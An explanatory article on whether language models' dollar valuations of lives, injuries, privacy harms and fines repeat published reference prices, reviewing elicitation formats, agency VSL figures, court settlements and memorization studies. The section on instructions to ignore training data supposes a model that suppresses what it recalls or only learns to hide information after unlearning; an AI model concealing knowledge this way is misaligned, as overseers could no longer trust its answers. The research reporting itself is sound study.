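# Recalled Reference Prices in Language Models' Dollar Valuations

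## Asking a language model for a dollar value

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. When asked what an hour in a queue, a broken wrist, a leaked medical record or a human life is worth, it will usually name an amount. A *dollar valuation* is an amount of money that a model states, or that researchers compute from its choices, as the worth of something. People already rely on such valuations when they ask models whether a purchase or a ballot measure is worth its cost. Researchers and firms also use models in place of survey respondents, as Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

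Models' training text also contains many prices for these things. Agencies publish a value for preventing a death, regulators announce fines, courts report settlements and data brokers post price lists. A *reference price* is a published amount like these, attached to a good or harm. A *recalled price* is a reference price that a model reproduces, exactly or approximately, from its training text.

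Suppose someone asks a model what preventing one death is worth, and it answers "about $14 million". The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has a very similar current figure, $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The model could have reached its answer in any of three ways, and the answer alone doesn't show which. It may have treated the question as one about American regulatory practice and repeated the official figure. It may have its own ranking, with a death far above an injury, and have taken from the agency only the dollar amount for the top of that ranking. Or it may have picked up a general sense of how much money people give up for safety from wage disputes, insurance advice, novels and court reports, and arrived near $14 million without copying anyone's figure.

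If the question is which value the Department of Transportation uses, $14.2 million is the right answer, and a model that gave its own opinion instead would be making a mistake. Recall is a measurement problem only when someone interprets the number as the model's own valuation, for instance to predict how an AI agent would trade a safety risk against a cost.

### What "worth" means in money

Economists define the money value of something to a person in two ways. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most the person would give up to obtain a good or avoid a harm. *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least the person would take to go without the good or put up with the harm. According to EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, WTP is measured from the situation without the improvement and WTA from the situation with it. Economists expect the two to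 be nearly equal when the sums are small relative to household wealth and substitutes exist. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, a person can't pay more than they can raise to escape certain death, but there may be no finite sum that would make them accept it.

Both definitions fit a language model awkwardly, because it has no household wealth and never pays. Alexander and Kling work around the lack of wealth by stating an income in the prompt. The lack of payment is harder to work around. Researchers can sometimes check a person's stated WTP against a real purchase, but a model buys nothing with its own money. The nearest equivalent Alexander and Kling can offer is whether a model's statements match its actions.

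Nobody sells the prevention of a death over a counter, so agencies build their figure up from small risks. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The arithmetic is short, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers for the public, sets it out with round numbers. Take 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the next year:

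- expected deaths prevented: 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1
- total payment: 100,000 × $100 = $10 million

The value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. The same calculation works with willingness to accept (WTA). CGO (2020), a policy paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, gives the example of a worker who requires at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Dividing $100 by 0.00001 gives a VSL of $10 million.

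Much of the evidence behind official figures is of this second kind. In a wage-risk study, economists collect data on wages and workplace deaths across industries and occupations, then estimate how much more a job pays for each added unit of fatal risk, controlling for other differences between jobs as far as the data allow. EPA has historically drawn its VSL mainly from such studies. It concedes that they describe people of working age, many of whom chose risky jobs, and that a fatal accident at work differs from a cancer caused by polluted air.

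EPA states that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not what any individual or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Because the term is easily misread that way, the agency proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction" and stating amounts in dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. A VSL of $10 million would then be stated as $10.

The wording of the question matters because "What is preventing one death worth?" could refer to one trapped miner or to a statistical death spread over a whole city, and a value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only to the statistical death. A model that gives $14 million for the miner has misapplied a VSL. This is weak evidence that the model recalled the number, since people make the same mistake. Researchers can also ask for the same trade-off in both units, per statistical life and per one-in-a-million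 risk of death. A model with one consistent rate that gives $10 million for the statistical life would give $10 for the risk.

### An open question, a vote or a series of choices

The simplest way to get an amount is to ask for it, as in "What is the most this household should pay?" Survey researchers call this an open-ended question. Each answer is already a WTP, so small samples and simple statistics are enough. EPA also records why the field largely moved away from it. Many people found the question hard, especially for goods they had never thought of buying, and many left it blank. When interviewers tried to help by opening with an amount and adjusting it up or down, the final answers depended on the opening amount, which had become an *anchor*, a number shown before a question that pulls the answer towards itself. Models rarely leave the question blank, but an open-ended question probably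 leaves them the most room for recall, because it resembles the sentences in which published figures appear.

The yes-or-no vote puts the amount into the question: would you support this policy if it cost you $500 a year? Deciding whether a value lies above or below $500 is easier than naming it. The price of that ease is information, since a single "yes" reveals only that the WTP is at least $500, and the researcher needs many votes at many amounts. Alexander and Kling ran a vote of this sort on six models, using a published survey about water quality in American river basins. They posed each scenario at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year, with ten independent draws at each level. One of their two ways of turning votes into a WTP fits a curve to the share of yes votes at tax *t*:

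Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β*t*)))

Here α measures the model's tendency to vote yes when the policy costs nothing, and β measures how much each extra dollar of tax reduces that tendency. The curve passes through one half where α = β*t*, so the estimated WTP, the tax at which the model votes yes half the time, is α/β. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 0.002, the WTP is $1,500, and the curve gives 88% yes votes at a tax of $500 and 12% at $2,500.

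The method needs β to be clearly above zero, and for some models it was not. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models in the test, voted yes in all 600 of its first-round draws, including those at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. A flat curve has no crossing point, so it yields no WTP. Alexander and Kling had earlier asked the same model an open question, for a household with a higher income, and its median answers were believable, between $575 and $1,650. Either format alone would have given a misleading picture of Haiku.

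Votes can also measure WTA. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with inconveniences such as waiting, hunger and pain. It defined the price of an inconvenience as the compensation that a model accepts with a probability of 0.5, the same halfway point used for WTP. For a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold, four of the models began to accept at €1 to €5. GPT-4o began at almost €150, and Mixtral refused every offer that involved pain.

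A third format never asks about the value of one thing at all. The model chooses repeatedly between two packages that differ in several features, price among them, and the researcher works out afterwards which weights would best explain the choices. Take an invented case with hotel rooms. Suppose a model's choices fit a score in which a harbor view adds 0.9 points and every extra dollar subtracts 0.006. The WTP for the view is the price increase that exactly cancels it:

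0.9 / 0.006 = $150

A room with the view at $350 then scores the same as an otherwise identical room without it at $200, and the model should pick each about half the time. If both coefficients were doubled, to 1.8 and 0.012, the model would choose more consistently, but their ratio, and so the WTP, would still be $150. The dollar value therefore depends on the ratio of the coefficients, not on either one alone.

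Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, ran this design on real models, with 240 pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to pay of about HK$1,349 for access to the hotel's club. The prompt asked only for the letter A or B, so the model never stated that figure and had no direct occasion to quote a price from memory, which is the format's main attraction for anyone worried about recall.

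This method has weaknesses too. Several smaller models tended to choose whichever room came first, or produced a price coefficient with the wrong sign, which implies that a higher price made them more likely to choose a room. Wording also affected the estimates. When Reusens and colleagues deleted the clause explaining what the club offers (breakfast and evening cocktails), Llama 3.3 70B's WTP for the club fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, so there was no trade-off to estimate.

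Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two goods without giving a price for either. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models compare outcomes of the form "N units of X" and fitted each good with a utility curve that rises with the logarithm of N. It used these curves to calculate an *exchange rate*, the number of units of one good that a model values as much as one unit of another. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. If one of the two goods is a sum of money, the exchange rate gives a dollar valuation of the other.

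In any format, the prompt also determines whose value the model is supposed to give. Reusens and colleagues tell the model that it is an assistant deciding for a user, while Alexander and Kling have it advise a household. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American, then had it choose between pairs of written life stories that differed in income, length of life and working conditions. Its answers may be a good estimate of what Americans want, but the model might choose differently without the role. A researcher who calls the answers the model's own values is assuming that it would not.

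### Three hypotheses about the source of the number

The explanations of the $14 million answer also apply to other valuations, and two terms help to state them. A model's *value ordering* is the ranking of goods or harms, from least to most important, that its answers imply. Its *money scale* is the rule that converts a position in that ordering into an amount of money.

1. The model repeats a separate published price for each item.
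2. The model has its own value ordering and borrows only the money scale from text.
3. The model has learned both the ordering and the trade-off rates from text in general, without copying any one figure.

Under hypothesis 1, a model asked to price a death, a lost finger and a leaked home address would take the first amount from an agency, the second perhaps from an injury compensation schedule and the third from a privacy settlement. Different institutions set those prices for different purposes, so the order of the amounts may not match how the model ranks the three harms when no money is involved. The model should also have trouble pricing a harm that has no published price.

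Hypothesis 2 predicts that the model's dollar amounts can change while its ranking stays the same. If someone persuades the model that a death counts for $1 million instead of $14 million, its figures for the finger and the address should also shrink but remain in the same order.

Hypothesis 3 is the most demanding because it requires the model to have learned how much income makes up for a lost year of life, not just that longer lives and higher incomes are better. The model would have to infer this rate from many passages in which people describe, envy or regret such trades. It should then be able to price an unfamiliar harm sensibly, and changing any single published figure should have little effect on its valuations.

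Abdel Haq and colleagues planned their experiment around the contrast between the first and the third. They reason that a model might match known facts about human preferences by reproducing published estimates, but it cannot reproduce estimates that do not exist yet. They therefore collected GPT-5.4's choices before the results of their own human survey were public, so the model could not have copied them. However, older VSL figures were still in the training text, and the model could have used them for the rate between money and years of life.

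Each hypothesis may also hold for some valuations and not others. A model could repeat an agency's well-known figure for a death but use general trade-off rates for an hour of waiting. Alexander and Kling raise an intermediate possibility, that a model applies a well-learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of household income with a discount for distance. A model using such a rule would not be copying a published price, and it could pass every consistency test they ran without considering the river at all.

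## Published prices for lives, injuries, violations and personal data

Four groups supply most of the published prices that a model might plausibly repeat: agencies that value deaths for cost-benefit analysis, regulators that levy fines, courts and their litigants, and companies that sell personal data. They reach their amounts in very different ways, which affects what an amount measures and how easily a researcher could recognize it in a model's answer.

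### Agency values for a death

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) reached its $14.2 million value of a statistical life by adjusting an older figure, not by using new evidence. DOT settled its method in 2013, with a value of $9.1 million for 2012, and has since raised it by 56% over thirteen years to account for inflation and real income growth. Earlier changes were more abrupt. The department started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to Gribbin (2008), in *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*. A 2008 revision based on later research produced $5.8 million, according to a memorandum with the same title by Trottenberg and Rivkin (2011).

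The department's guidance also prices injuries, as fixed fractions of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The fraction is 0.003 for a minor injury and 0.593 for a critical one:

- minor injury: 0.003 × $14.2 million = $42,600
- critical injury: 0.593 × $14.2 million = about $8.4 million

Injury values are set as fractions of the VSL, so when the VSL rises, they all rise with it and their ranking stays the same. A model that had memorized the fractions and the VSL would therefore look much like one that had its own ranking and took only the dollar scale from published figures.

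EPA's figure has a separate origin. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), an appendix to its guidelines, lists 26 estimates that economists published between 1974 and 1991, 21 of them from labor markets and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars they run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The agency fits a Weibull distribution to them, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative, and takes its mean:

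mean = scale × Γ(1 + 1/shape) = 11.91 × Γ(1.66) ≈ $10.7 million

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A plain average of the 26 estimates gives nearly the same result, but their median is only about $8.6 million because a few very high estimates raise the mean. If EPA had used the median of the same estimates, its official value would be about a fifth lower.

EPA has published this estimate at several price levels: $4.8 million in its 2000 guidelines (in 1990 dollars), $7.4 million on its public page (in 2006 dollars) and the $10.7 million above. In recent rules the agency used $12 million, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (2026), in *Issues in Science and Technology*. At least four amounts therefore appear in text about "EPA's value of a life", often without the dollar year that would reconcile them. The Department of Transportation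 used yet another value, $12.5 million for 2022.

Australia's official value has an even narrower base. *The value of life revisited* (Abelson, 2024) reports that the Commonwealth adopted A$3.5 million in 2008 on the recommendation of a report it had commissioned from Abelson. In *Value of statistical life* (2023), the Office of Impact Analysis called Abelson's estimates dated but still the best available for public agencies, and used a wage index to update them to A$5.3 million. The Office's January 2026 edition gives A$5.87 million in 2025 dollars, and another version from the same month gives A$5.9 million.

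Both 2026 versions also value one year of life at A$253,000. Discounting, which counts later years for less, links this amount to the value for a whole life. At the 3% rate in the 2023 edition, A$253,000 a year for 40 years has a present value of about A$5.85 million, close to the whole-life value. EPA does not recommend pricing life-years this way, because the method assumes that every year is worth the same, which some studies contradict.

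British officials often work with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the person's health. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the health department took its figure of £70,000 per QALY from the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual. NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. A model that recalls a British value for a healthy year could be off by a factor of three if the figure comes from the wrong institution.

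*Issues in Science and Technology* explains that EPA has typically valued an illness at the cost of treatment plus lost days of work and school, which leaves out pain and suffering. The price of a death is instead based on what people would give up to avoid the risk, so the ratio between the two amounts is a poor guide to how much worse death is than illness.

### Income, wages and what a VSL measures

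How much people spend on safety depends on how much money they have. Viscusi, in *Pricing Lives*, considers about US$10 million (in 2015 dollars) the most reliable estimate from American labor markets, and transfers it to other countries according to their incomes. The usual formula for such a transfer is:

VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B / income in A)^η

The exponent η is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. With η = 1, a country with half the income has half the VSL. For Australia, Viscusi estimates a VSL of A$10.0 million, more than double the official value at the time.

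A poor country's VSL is low because its people have less to spend on safety, and it does not show that their deaths matter less. EPA analysts may raise the VSL for expected income growth, but they use the same amount for rich and poor Americans. EPA's science advisers supported this policy. *Utility Engineering* calculated exchange rates for GPT-4o at which lives in Pakistan are worth more than lives in the United States. Income-adjusted VSLs give the opposite order, so official VSLs are an unlikely source for GPT-4o's ordering.

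Economists also disagree about whether wage-risk studies measure what they are supposed to. In a statistics blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, Gelman (2026) objects to a newspaper's statement that workers demand higher pay for deadlier jobs. The post relies on the economist Peter Dorman, who also commented on it. Dorman argues that wage data can be consistent with a danger premium without showing that one exists. To show that, he says, researchers would need to observe how employers and workers settle on pay and report how the effect varies between jobs. He adds that workers who persuade themselves not to notice a danger will ask for less money to face it.

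Some commenters disagreed and cited newer studies, including one of Alaskan fishing crews and one of wages after safety inspections. Dorman thought a risk premium was plausible for the fishing crews, because the dangers are vivid and capable workers are scarce, but doubted that the study had separated the danger of bad weather from its unpleasantness. Another commenter accepted the newer evidence that risky work pays more, but agreed with Dorman that the survey regressions of the 1990s could not have settled the question.

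That concession weakens EPA's number more than it weakens the general idea. Some dangerous jobs very likely do pay a premium, but EPA's $10.7 million comes from studies published by 1991, which EPA warns may contain considerable measurement error and reflect outdated preferences.

### EPA's air-quality rules since January 2026

EPA (2026) announced in the economic analysis of a rule on combustion turbines that it had stopped putting dollar amounts on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, where its VSL had mattered most. It will still count tons of emissions, and may resume the dollar estimates once it is confident enough in the modeling. EPA says earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially when analysts multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. Such an average ignores where the pollution occurs and who breathes it.

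Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published probability ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades, after repeated outside review. They also point out that the turbine analysis keeps its dollar estimates of industry's costs, with only six lines on their uncertainty. The second objection is hard to answer, because uncertainty is a reason to report a range, and dropping the dollar amount from only one side of the comparison favors the other side.

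EPA's public page, which the agency updated later the same month, still gives an official recommended VSL of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis. A model's answer that EPA values a statistical death at around $11 million is correct about the guidance but out of date about air-quality rules. A model might also have learned the opposite error, that EPA's VSL is zero, from the newspaper article that Gelman discusses, which described the agency's new answer as "effectively zero dollars." That phrase fairly describes the effect on a sum of costs and benefits, but EPA has not published a VSL of zero.

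Economists outside EPA still publish dollar estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing greenhouse gas standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants loses about $780 billion in air-quality benefits. Future training text will therefore contain new dollar estimates of deaths from air pollution even if EPA writes none.

### Fines

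Regulators set fines mainly to change behavior. Article 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, caps fines for the most serious infringements at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For mishandling the same customer data, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face a cap of €400 million, while a small firm would face a cap of €20 million. To set a fine within the cap, regulators weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement, the number of people affected, intent and other circumstances. The fine must also be large enough to deter infringements.

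Regulators may need to set a fine well above the harm just to deter violations. Suppose a violation does $100 of damage and regulators catch one in ten. A $100 fine would cost a company an average of only $10 per violation, so the fine has to reach $1,000 before the expected cost equals the damage. Treating the $1,000 as the size of the harm would overstate it tenfold.

American law often sets a maximum penalty for each violation. The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of its rule on children's online privacy. It set that amount in January 2025 by multiplying the 2024 maximum, $51,744, by 1.02598 in its yearly adjustment for inflation. The number of violations in a case is a separate legal question, so the amount per violation does not translate directly into an amount per child.

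### Court awards and settlements

Privacy losses and many copyright losses are difficult to prove in dollars, so legislatures sometimes set *statutory damages*, an amount that a court can award without proof of the actual loss. The US Copyright Act provides for $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act sets $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. These amounts have to make a lawsuit worth bringing as well as compensate the victim.

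Most large cases settle, and the amount per person then depends on bargaining and on how many people file claims. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that it had violated the Illinois law by creating face templates from users' photographs without proper consent. About 6.9 million people were eligible, which works out at $94 each. Fewer than a quarter filed claims, so when the court approved the settlement in 2021, it expected each claimant to receive at least $345. If everyone eligible had filed, each would have received less than $94 for the same harm, after legal fees.

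Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers about 480,000 works, at roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. That is four times the ordinary statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for willful infringement. At the maximum, the total would have been about $72 billion, which could have ruined the company. The $3,000 reflects the risks each side faced at trial, not what a book is worth to its author, its readers or a model that trains on it.

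### Data brokers and one harm at several prices

Data brokers collect information about people and sell it to advertisers, insurers and other buyers. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2023 that they had bought identifiable records about American military personnel for as little as 12 cents each. Prices can be this low because brokers sell in bulk and can sell the same record repeatedly. The price reflects what one more copy is worth to a buyer. It doesn't measure what the person in the record would accept for it, because that person takes no part in the sale.

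Take an invented video service that gives a broker the names and viewing histories of one million subscribers without their consent. The US Video Privacy Protection Act provides for damages of $2,500 per person. Suppose that the broker pays the 12 cents from the Duke study, and that the subscribers later settle for $30 million, of which a third goes to lawyers and 100,000 people claim a share. The same disclosure then has these prices:

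- sale to the broker: $0.12 per subscriber, $120,000 in total
- settlement divided among all subscribers: $30 each
- payment to those who claim: $200 each
- statutory damages: $2,500 per subscriber, $2.5 billion in total

For the same harm, the highest price per person is about 21,000 times the lowest. A model could be repeating a published price whether it gives "about 10 cents" or "a few thousand dollars".

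| Published price | Amount | Year | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT, value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | base year 2025 | Older estimate, raised for prices and incomes |
| EPA, value of a statistical life | $10.7 million | 2022 dollars | Mean of a curve fitted to 26 estimates |
| Office of Impact Analysis, value of a statistical life | A$5.87 million | 2025 dollars | Older estimate, raised by a wage index |
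| UK Green Book, healthy year of life | £70,000 | as reported in 2025 | Value for appraising public policy |
| GDPR, ceiling on fines | €20 million or 4% of turnover | in force since 2018 | Deterrence and company size |
| US children's privacy rule, per violation | up to $53,088 | 2025 | Deterrence, with inflation adjustment |
| US Copyright Act, per work | $750 to $150,000 | amounts set in 1999 | Legislation |
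| Illinois biometric privacy law, per violation | $1,000 or $5,000 | 2008 | Legislation |
| Video Privacy Protection Act, per person | $2,500 | 1988 | Legislation |
| Facebook face-template settlement, per claimant | at least $345 | 2021 | Bargaining and number of claims |
| Anthropic settlement, per book | about $3,000 | 2025 | Bargaining and risk at trial |
| Data broker, per record | from $0.12 | 2023 | Bulk demand from buyers |

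### Marks of a recalled price

Some features of these prices would be surprising in a fresh judgment, and odd digits are the easiest to spot. Nobody who weighed a child's privacy from scratch would arrive at $53,088, so a model that gives this amount has almost certainly seen it. Round digits are much weaker evidence of a fresh judgment, because a model can round a recalled price, as the Australian office rounded A$5.87 million to A$5.9 million.

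An outdated figure is another sign that a model is recalling a published price. A model that in late 2026 values a statistical death at $9.6 million may be repeating the Department of Transportation's value for 2015, and one that gives $7.4 million may be recalling EPA's estimate without its dollar year. Near matches can mislead, though, because the department's 14 yearly values lie so close together that any answer between $9.1 million and $14.2 million falls within $350,000 of one of them. An answer of $10 million is close to the values for 2016 and 2017, but it is also an obvious round number and the result of EPA's textbook example. Researchers should decide before the test which figures count as matches and how close a match must be.

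Researchers can detect recall by asking the same question in two national currencies. If a model has one valuation of a statistical death, its answers in American and Australian dollars should differ by roughly the exchange rate. If it instead answers $14.2 million and A$5.9 million, it has probably switched from one government's figure to another's. The model might reasonably assume that the question in Australian dollars concerns Australians, who have lower average incomes, but that would not explain so large a gap, because Viscusi's income-adjusted value for Australia is 79% of the American one.

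Legislators set legal maximums for the worst cases, so these figures are easy to recognize when a model applies them to lesser harms. A model that prices a minor leak of email addresses at €20 million has probably substituted the maximum GDPR fine for the cost of the harm. A value of $150,000 for one copied book probably also comes from a legal maximum. A smaller round amount, such as the $5,000 that the Illinois law sets for intentional or reckless violations, is weaker evidence of recall, since a model could easily produce it without having the law in its training data.

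## How models recall exact figures from training text

A language model has no table of fines in which to look up $53,088. It consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them so that the model predicts text better. The model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

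Suppose the training text includes the sentence "The maximum penalty under the children's privacy rule is $53,088 per violation." Training on this sentence changes the weights slightly, so that "53" becomes more probable after the words leading up to the dollar sign and the sign itself, and "088" becomes more probable after "$53,". After enough similar sentences, a question that shares some of the words can lead the model to produce the whole number. The figure exists in the model only as this tendency, so a question in different words may lead it to produce another figure or none.

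Each repetition of a figure in the training text pushes the weights in the same direction, so frequent figures should be easier to recall than rare ones. When the text gives several figures for one thing, the model divides probability among them. In an invented example, 60% of passages about EPA's value of a statistical life (VSL) continue with $7.4 million and 40% with $10.7 million. A model that has learned these proportions and samples from them would answer $7.4 million about 60% of the time, although both amounts are the same estimate in different years' dollars.

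Most of the evidence on exact recall comes from economic forecasting, where researchers worry that when they ask a model to "forecast" a past year, its training data already includes the outcome. These studies do not cover valuations, but their figures resemble reference prices because official bodies and exchanges publish them and many other texts repeat them.

### Exact recall of economic data

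In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the value of a named statistic on a given date. They compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with its answers for later dates. GPT-4o's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training text ends, was October 2023.

| Figure requested | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
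| US unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| US inflation | 0.04 percentage points | 0.38 percentage points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Share prices, largest fifth of companies | 11.29% | 27.32% |
| Share prices, smallest fifth of companies | 24.70% | 97.83% |

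The S&P 500 result covers 8,488 trading days, and no forecaster could come within 0.61% on average without seeing the prices. But small errors can also occur without recall. When the prompt included the index's two previous closing values, the average error after the cutoff was only 0.64%, because the index rarely moves far in a day. In that version, the evidence of recall was the direction of the change, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after it. Similarly, if a valuation prompt mentions an amount close to a published price, an answer near that price is weak evidence that the model remembered it.

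Recall was better for large companies and recent years. Over roughly the last decade before the cutoff, the average error was 3.16% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.24% for the smallest fifth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute such gaps to how much text exists about each company, which is plausible, but they did not count the text. Prominence did not always help. GPT-4o's error was 0.37% for Meta, which listed in 2012, and 36.44% for Apple, whose prices it mostly underestimated. Stock splits may explain part of Apple's error. Price charts often adjust old prices for later splits, so the training text contains more than one Apple share price for the same day.

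### Instructions to ignore what the model has read

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether an instruction could stop GPT-4o from recalling figures. They told it to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% of quarters after it. After the model's real training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, although that figure is based on only six quarters.

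GPT-4o's behavior depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. The 98.0% comes from a version that put it only in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the rest. With the instruction in the user's message alone, it refused 32 times and its accuracy was 67%. These accuracy figures can't show whether GPT-4o had stopped using the later data or was only playing the role of a forecaster from 2010.

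Hiding the identifying details worked no better. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders in chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the correct quarter and year 93% of the time. It identified 66% of the calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. A model may therefore still connect a question with $14.2 million after a researcher replaces "the US Department of Transportation" with "a government agency".

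### The non-identification argument

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that no instruction of this kind can reveal what a model would have said without the later data. In statistics, a quantity is *non-identified* when different values of it are compatible with exactly the same observations. Call the model's actual weights θ, and call θₜ the weights that the same training would have produced from text written up to date *t*. The researcher wants the answer that θₜ would give but can only question θ. The proof goes as follows:

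1. Assume that for every possible answer, some setting of the weights would produce it. This is a mild assumption for a large network.
2. Suppose that θ, told to ignore everything after *t*, answers that growth exceeded 2.5%.
3. Imagine a world in which θₜ would have given the same answer.
4. Imagine another world with the same θ, the same instruction and the same answer, but in which θₜ would have answered that growth was below 2.5%.
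5. The researcher's observations are identical in both worlds, so they cannot show which world is the real one. Adding more instructions doesn't help, because the two worlds can agree on the responses to all of them.

Any answer could therefore be the one θₜ would have produced. A wrong forecast is as uninformative as a right one, because the model may have suppressed an outcome it could recall. Further training to make the model "forget" has the same problem, because it may only teach the model to hide the information. The argument does not apply where later knowledge makes no difference, such as when a model copies a reported number from a document.

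The proof is this strong because it assumes nothing about how θ and θₜ are related. Two models trained in the same way on mostly the same text would probably agree on many questions, and a researcher who assumes some such link can learn something from the outputs. The proof shows that this assumption has to come from outside the outputs, but it doesn't rule out every reasonable assumption.

The argument of Lopez-Lira and colleagues can be extended to dollar valuations by replacing the date with the published price, though this goes beyond what they prove. Let θ₋ be the weights that the same training would have produced from text without any reference price for preventing a death. The researcher wants to know the valuation θ₋ would give, but observes only that θ gives $14 million. θ₋ might also have given $14 million, having picked up a similar rate from wage disputes and insurance advice,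 or it might have given $3 million. Telling the model to disregard official figures does not show which is true. If the answer stays at $14 million, the model may have disregarded the figures and reached the same answer anyway, or it may have ignored the instruction. If the answer drops to $8 million, the model may be imitating someone who has never read a government guideline.

Recall is harder to detect and remove in valuations than in forecasts. An implausibly accurate forecast suggests recall, but a valuation of a life has no correct answer to check it against. For forecasts, a date also separates the text to exclude fairly cleanly, while official prices have influenced journalism, court arguments and textbooks that never cite them. Deleting every sentence that contains "$14.2 million" would leave much of that influence in place, so it is unclear which text θ₋ should be trained on. Data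 from after the cutoff are still useful for both, which is why Abdel Haq and colleagues collected GPT-5.4's choices before their life-story survey was public.

### Approximate and mistaken recall

A model's answer can come from published figures without matching any of them. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the US Federal Reserve Board asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for quarterly statistics going back to the 1940s. They asked ten times for each quarter and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment but 1.07 points for GDP growth. Its answers followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings.

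GDP is a revealing case because the government publishes a first estimate and later revises it. Crane and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the two figures that best predicted the model's answers between 1980 and 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 0.41 on the first estimate and 0.59 on the revised one. With an invented first estimate of 2% and a revised figure of 3%, that gives:

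0.41 × 2% + 0.59 × 3% = 2.59%

A researcher searching for exact matches would find neither 2% nor 3% in this answer and might conclude that the model had worked out the figure itself. However, if a model repeats the first estimate in some answers and the revised one in others, the averages and the regression will show a blend that no single answer contains. Researchers looking for recalled prices should therefore examine the individual answers before averaging them.

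A blended valuation could also be traced to the wrong source. The midpoint of EPA's $7.4 million and $10.7 million is $9.05 million, which is within $50,000 of the Department of Transportation's value for 2012, so a test that accepts near matches would attribute the answer to the wrong agency.

Crane and colleagues also found that errors roughly doubled for most series over the year before the knowledge cutoff. They suggest the training text may cover recent months less thoroughly, since books and papers that discuss a figure appear long after its release. A model may therefore recall last year's official VSL less reliably than the figure it replaced.

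Some recalled figures are wrong. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked models about 100 prediction-market events that predated each model's cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct number-one song on an American chart but treated the chart of July 15, 2023 as the one for July 13. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout were wrong about almost all the weather and political events that they reported recognizing. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event that it reported recalling.

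Newer models still make such mistakes. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 prediction-market questions that closed in 2023 and 2024. An answer scored 1 if the outcome and the supporting facts were correct, 0.5 if the outcome was correct but the facts contained clear errors, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across models and subjects. The models forecast future events worst where they had misremembered similar past events, and only somewhat worse than usual where they had recalled nothing. The study was observational, so a shortage of training text on a subject could have caused both the false memories and the poor forecasts.

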